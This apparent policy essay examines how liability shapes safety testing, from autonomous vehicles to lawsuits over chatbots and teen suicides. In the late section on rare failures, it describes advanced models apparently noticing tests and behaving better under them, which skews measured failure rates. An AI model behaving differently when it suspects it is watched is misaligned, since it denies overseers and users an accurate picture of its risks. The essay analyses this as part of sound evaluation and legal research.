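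In Helland and Tabarrok's model, shared liability can leave both sides too careless because each pays only part of the cost of an accident. Suppose an accident costs $5 million, of which the manufacturer pays 70% and the owner 30%. A precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point saves society $50,000, but it saves the manufacturer only $35,000 and the owner only $15,000, so neither would spend $40,000 on it. Raising the manufacturer's share to 100% would fix its incentive but leave the owner with no financial reason to be careful.

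With AI, this matters most for users who can prevent harm, such as a programmer who checks a model's code. It should matter little for the Florida pastor, who risked his own life and had no easy way to check the chatbot's advice. A pedestrian hit by an automated car has even less chance to prevent the accident.

The law probably had only a modest effect on the incentive to test new aircraft, because manufacturers stayed liable for the first 18 years. If a company can earn 7% a year on its money, $1 million in damages 18 years from now costs it about $300,000 today.

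According to AVweb's *GARA*, a manufacturer can lose the immunity by knowingly misleading the federal aviation regulator or concealing information from it. People on the ground can still sue, and Polinsky and Shavell's distinction between customers and strangers supports this exception. A safe harbour for AI could copy both limits.

### Judging an automated car by its tests

Self-driving cars are the closest parallel to AI models, because one piece of software drives thousands of vehicles. In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Geistfeld proposed that courts judge the software by how safely the whole fleet drives, so a single crash would not prove the design defective.

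Under Geistfeld's proposal, a manufacturer would satisfy its duty to design a safe driving system if adequate premarket testing showed that the system's aggregate performance was reasonably safe. It would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk. Geistfeld suggested conveying that risk through the cost of insuring the car, which buyers understand more easily than crash statistics. The manufacturer would remain strictly liable for crashes caused by a malfunction, such as a programming error or broken hardware.

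This would make test records much more valuable than they are under a presumption of defect, because manufacturers could use good results to defeat many claims. But results that a court can trust are hard to produce. In 2008, human drivers had a rate of 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a system was no worse, a manufacturer would have to test it for about 225 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, more than 22 years. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on simulations and on data from less serious crashes, which happen more often but may not predict deaths well.

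Averages can also hide dangers to particular people. A system that halves deaths overall could still be worse than a human driver at noticing wheelchair users. Geistfeld would require manufacturers to treat the safety of bystanders and passengers equally, which partly addresses this, but courts would also need separate results for different groups of bystanders.

The proposal would require a similar baseline for chatbots. A court could, for example, compare a model's medical advice with that of a nurse on a telephone helpline. But for many uses of AI, nobody keeps figures like those for road deaths.

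### When liability delays the launch

Dawid and Muehlheusser (2022), in *Smart Products*, model a company that invests in the safety of an automated vehicle and chooses when to launch it. In their model, stringent liability delays the launch and can even reduce the investment in safety.

As a simplified example, suppose a $35 million testing programme would cut the expected harm from each car from $2,000 to $1,000. The programme would save the company money on every car sold, so it would be worth less if liability led the company to launch later and sell fewer cars.

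| Share of the harm the company pays | Cars sold | Damages saved by testing | Is testing worth $35 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100,000 | $30 million | No |
| 70% | 60,000 | $42 million | Yes |
| 100% | 25,000 | $25 million | No |

The result depends on how sharply sales fall. If the company could still sell more than 35,000 cars at full liability, it would run the programme. Viscusi and Moore found a similar pattern in manufacturers' research spending.

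The effects of delaying a release depend on the product. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, each year of delay means more deaths on American roads, where about 40,000 people die annually. If a system is still dangerous, delay prevents injuries, whether or not the company uses the time to test.

### The verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that his car drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

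On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a death. It was the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by WSHB, a law firm that defends companies. The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the blame, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026), and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

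The case concerned Tesla's marketing as well as how well the software worked. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 promotional video, later revealed to have been staged, that told viewers the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, stresses that the jury could compare this kind of marketing with Tesla's internal evidence. A company that tests its system and describes its limits honestly would give a jury less reason to punish it.

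The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, which an expert hired by the plaintiffs then recovered from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. In a separate Florida case over a 19-year-old's death, her family alleges that Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. The family has asked the court for penalties that would end the case in its favour. Such penalties can be much harsher than a rebuttable presumption, but they punish a company for withholding test records rather than for failing to run tests.

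The judge refused to overturn the Benavides verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury mainly blamed the driver. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

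The Chamber also objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. If the appeals court accepts this argument, carmakers would have less reason to test safeguards that their competitors don't use, much as they would under a state-of-the-art defence based on industry custom.

The punitive damages raised what Tesla owed to more than five times the compensation. Under the limit the three states propose, it would still owe four times as much. That is more than enough to make testing unattractive in the worked example, but only if juries punish a developer that repaired most of the problems it found. Benavides, like the Pinto case, is weak evidence that juries do this.

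The verdict also came too late to explain Tesla's most prominent safety change to Autopilot. In December 2023 the company recalled about 2 million cars in the United States to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers, after a federal investigation of more than two years.

### What developers publish before launch

Some developers of driverless vehicles now publish a good deal about how they decide a system is ready. In 2021 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published simulations based on 72 fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. In 2023 Waymo explained how it builds a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to release. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published its own framework in 2021.

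These documents describe the companies' methods more fully than their results. An outsider can see which claims Aurora thinks it must prove before a launch, but not most of the evidence for them.

Permit requirements explain some of this work. California requires companies to report on their testing and to get separate permits to test with a safety driver, test without one and offer rides to the public. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise reportedly settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million. Losing its permits and the public's trust was far more expensive than the settlement. General Motors, which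 had spent more than $10 billion on the business, stopped funding the taxis about a year after the crash.

Texas did not require a special permit when Aurora began driverless deliveries there in May 2025, but the company still published a safety report. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Texas the following month and published much less about its testing. Both companies faced the same state liability law, so neither that law nor the permit rules easily explains the difference.

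Reputation better explains what these companies publish. Aurora has to persuade freight companies to trust it with their cargo, and Waymo has to win over passengers and city officials, while Tesla already had millions of customers and a famous brand. The evidence from medical devices suggests that fear of lawsuits would by itself discourage publication. Liability may still influence the tests these companies keep private, but what they publish can't show how much.

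## AI lawsuits and the testing of frontier models

Chatbot developers now face lawsuits that focus on how they tested their models. These cases have produced detailed allegations and denials, but so far no findings about whether a frontier developer tested enough.

### The Raine family's case against OpenAI

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event. They say OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to meet that date, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. They quote an unnamed employee who said the company "planned the launch after-party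 prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

The Raines attribute the one-week claim to press reports. Lawyers in later cases have repeated it, for example in the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), but the repetition adds little evidence if they all rely on the same reports.

The Raines also criticise the kind of tests OpenAI ran. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published test results that included the older GPT-4o. GPT-4o had handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in tests with a single harmful question, but only 73.5% of the time in tests with several rounds of conversation. The Raines infer that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single-question tests before launching GPT-4o, although it had designed the model for long conversations.

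If that inference is right, the extra months might have made little difference. OpenAI could have spent them asking more single questions and still reported a perfect score. But the inference needs proof, and the two scores may not be directly comparable if the second test also used harder questions. The family would also have to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have tested long conversations in May 2024.

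OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company told the court GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around the safeguards. The family could reply that a system that detected the danger so often should have ended the conversation. Under the malfunction doctrine, they might reach a jury with the conversations as their only evidence, and OpenAI would then need its test records to respond.

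OpenAI also invokes Section 230 as a defence. This federal law largely protects online platforms from liability for the content on them. Whether it covers text that a company's own AI generates is uncertain. If it does, OpenAI could win regardless of how well it tested.

OpenAI also grades its models on a scorecard, which records a model's capabilities in several categories of risk and the risk that remains after safeguards, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). GPT-4o's scorecard, which OpenAI published about three months after the launch, covered cybersecurity, biological threats, persuasion and autonomy. Good grades in those categories would be weak evidence about how the model treated a suicidal teenager.

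The case is still at an early stage. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. As of early December, the court appears not to have set a trial date or ruled on OpenAI's testing.

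Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the court found common questions of law and fact in the cases. Plaintiffs in coordinated cases usually share the documents they obtain. A single test of GPT-4o could therefore affect many cases at once, hurting OpenAI if the test was bad and helping it if the test was convincing.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

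Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which ran the companion chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her product liability claim because software is not a tangible good.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway largely refused to dismiss the suit. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. That distinction would be hard to apply to the Florida pastor's case. The lack of a safeguard that sends people with urgent symptoms to a doctor looks like a defect, but the bad advice itself looks more like an idea. Plaintiffs therefore have a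 reason to base their claims on missing or faulty safeguards, which developers can test for.

The Dispatch explains that a judge at the stage of Conway's ruling assumes that everything the plaintiff alleges is true and asks whether the plaintiff could win. Conway therefore did not find that Character.AI was defective. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, according to AI Productivity's *California Court Consolidates 12+ ChatGPT Harm and Suicide Lawsuits Against OpenAI*, so no jury will decide whether it tested the app properly, and no appeals court will review Conway's ruling.

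The law blogger Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expects that the decision will encourage more lawsuits but thinks early victories may give plaintiffs false hope. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) warns that even defendants with good legal arguments may face extensive discovery into internal testing and risk assessments long before trial. This discovery would affect even a developer that expects to win, much as fewer new devices appeared during lawsuits whether or not the manufacturer eventually won.

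### State lawsuits over safety claims

On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging mainly that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also accuse it of rushing from one model to the next with insufficient safety testing. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). All of these claims remain allegations.

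A developer can reduce the risk of such a claim by testing its products before describing them as safe, or by saying less about safety. Saying less is cheaper, so these suits may make marketing more careful without increasing testing. They are more likely to improve testing if customers insist on evidence of safety, because the developer then can't stay quiet.

### Have developers changed their testing?

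The public evidence is thin, and none of it clearly shows that a frontier developer added, dropped or weakened a test because of liability.

The most suggestive change came a week after the Raines sued, when OpenAI announced that more than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise it on mental health and help evaluate its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI also began sending some sensitive conversations to models that followed its safety rules more consistently. The lawsuit may have prompted or hastened these steps, but the death had also brought OpenAI much bad publicity, and some of the work may have begun earlier.

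OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it will keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". A defendant has good reason to say this. In California, a jury hearing a strict liability claim may learn about improvements the company made after the injury, so linking a new test to a lawsuit could look like an admission.

OpenAI's tests of longer conversations can't be a response to the Raine suit, because the results came out 19 days before it was filed. Garcia's earlier suit against a competitor might have influenced the tests, but so might user complaints or ordinary research.

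Those results show how publishing a better test can create legal risk. OpenAI used a more realistic method to evaluate a new model, the method revealed a weakness in an old one, and the Raines' lawyers put the score in their complaint. The state attorneys general also cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A cautious lawyer could conclude from both examples that a developer should publish less or leave older models out of its comparisons.

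OpenAI has continued to publish unwelcome results, including its June 2026 finding about biological threats. This is some evidence that lawsuits haven't stopped the company from publishing such findings, but outsiders can't see which results it kept private.

Securities filings also provide little evidence about testing. Microsoft, also a defendant in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, has warned investors in its annual reports that failures of its AI systems could lead to legal liability. Such warnings help protect a company if its share price falls and shareholders sue. They show that Microsoft's lawyers take the risk seriously, but not whether its engineers test differently.

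Character.AI responded mainly by restricting its product. In November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. This may have protected teenagers more reliably than any test, but it also removed much of the company's reason to find out how its characters interacted with them.

### Other reasons to test

New state laws will make any effect of liability harder to identify. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and manage severe risks. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law will require frameworks from developers with annual revenue above $500 million and incident reports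 within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's law also starts in 2027, but it goes further than the others by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to do so (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

The New York and Illinois laws take effect less than a month after the European Union's new liability presumptions. If developers report more testing in 2027, researchers will struggle to tell which change caused it. Comparing states won't help much, because a developer usually sells the same model in all of them.

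Comparing types of test might better separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the state laws. The state laws concentrate on catastrophic risks, while most of the lawsuits concern suicide, violence, delusions and bad advice. If developers expanded their mental health tests much faster than their biological ones, the state laws would be unlikely to explain the difference. Bad publicity could still plausibly explain it, since it tends to concern the same harms as the lawsuits.

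Published frameworks can also affect liability directly by giving plaintiffs a standard to hold the developer to. The Raines allege that OpenAI's own framework called for extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, and that its staff were dismayed that the company treated its new protocol as an afterthought. To avoid this accusation, a developer can follow its framework more closely or write a vaguer one.

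Government evaluators test models for free, which can prompt fixes that the threat of damages alone would not. A study that counted only the resulting safeguards could wrongly attribute them to liability.

Competition often pushes developers to test less. The Raines allege that OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in less than a year as it put market dominance ahead of safety. Nobody knows how much of that increase depended on launching a day before Google's event, but even 1% of it would be about $2.1 billion, almost nine times what the jury ordered Tesla to pay in the Autopilot case. Concern for reputation can offset this pressure if customers learn of dangers quickly, particularly business customers who can demand test results before they buy.

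### When more tests give a worse answer

More testing makes a developer more likely to find rare failures. Suppose a chatbot wrongly reassures people with urgent symptoms in one conversation out of 1,000. A developer that tests 1,000 independent, realistic conversations has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. It would need to test about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Extra tests don't help if they all differ from real use in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that advanced models often suspect they are being tested. If a model noticed 90% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, but failed in 1% of conversations where it did not suspect a test, the developer would measure a failure rate of 0.1%. Users whose conversations raised no suspicion would experience a rate of 1%. Running more of the same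 tests would make the developer's estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 1%.

A court could then face test records that are honest and extensive but still misleading. Under a negligence rule, the developer might argue that it had done what a reasonable company could do. That argument would be weaker if the developer knew that its model often recognised tests and did not try to correct for this, for example by testing with conversations taken from real use.

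There is no agreed standard for a good evaluation. Two developers can each report a 99% score on self-harm after using different questions, grading methods and definitions of failure. Requiring a minimum number of tests would not make these scores comparable. Developers also often use another AI model to grade the answers, which is fast but may introduce errors.

Outside evaluators can reduce a developer's temptation to choose flattering tests, but they usually need the developer's permission. The developer can decide how long they have, whether they see the model without its safeguards, and whether they may publish. Evaluators may also worry that being too critical will lose them access to the next model. The Illinois audits may help, though an auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its framework will not discover whether the framework's tests are weak.

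### Telling rigorous testing from a paper record

Most judges and jurors would need experts to assess an AI evaluation. In American federal courts, the judge first decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear. The judge can consider factors such as whether anyone has tested the method, how often it gives wrong answers and whether specialists generally accept it. Many AI evaluations would do poorly on the last two. A judge might then exclude useful evidence, or admit both sides' experts and leave jurors to choose the more impressive one. Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert, but they may struggle to find one with no ties to a leading developer.

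A court could still learn a good deal from questions that don't require an agreed standard.

| Question | Useful evidence | What could still mislead the court |
|---|---|---|
| Could a bad result have delayed the launch? | Dated results, launch plans and staff requests for more time | A pass mark so low that the model was certain to meet it |
| Did the tests resemble real use? | A comparison of test conversations with users' conversations | Tests that covered the right topics but were much shorter |
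| Did the results predict later failures? | Failure rates before and after release | Logs and complaints that capture only some of the failures |
| Were outside testers free to report problems? | Their contracts, their access and their original reports | Testers who softened their findings to win more work |
| Can the tests find known flaws? | A trial on copies of the model with flaws that an expert has planted | Planted flaws that are easier to find than natural ones |

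The Raines allege that OpenAI set GPT-4o's launch date before it knew whether the model was safe. If true, this would suggest that the tests had little chance of changing the decision. But a company can set a date and still be willing to cancel the launch, so the court would need to know what happened to earlier launches when test results were bad. A developer that had delayed or altered several models because of its tests would have a strong answer to the allegation.

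The second would expose the weakness the family sees in single-question tests, without the court having to decide how many tests are enough. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, judges would look at how much time and access the red-teamers had, which is easier to document than whether the tests worked.

The most direct way to check a developer's tests is to plant flaws and see whether the tests find them. A neutral expert could train 20 copies of the model to misbehave in different ways, such as dismissing chest pain late in a conversation, and run the developer's original tests on each. If the tests caught only six, the court would know that they had missed 14 serious flaws, even if the developer had filed extensive results. The German court asked a similar question when it considered whether a pressure test was strong enough to find dangerous bottles.

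The method has limits. The expert needs to plant flaws like those that arise naturally, and a test that finds most of them could still have missed the one that injured the plaintiff. The method would be too expensive for a small claim, though cost would be much less of an obstacle in coordinated cases where many families are suing over the same model. A developer could defend its scores this way only if it had kept the tests themselves, including the questions and the grading rules.
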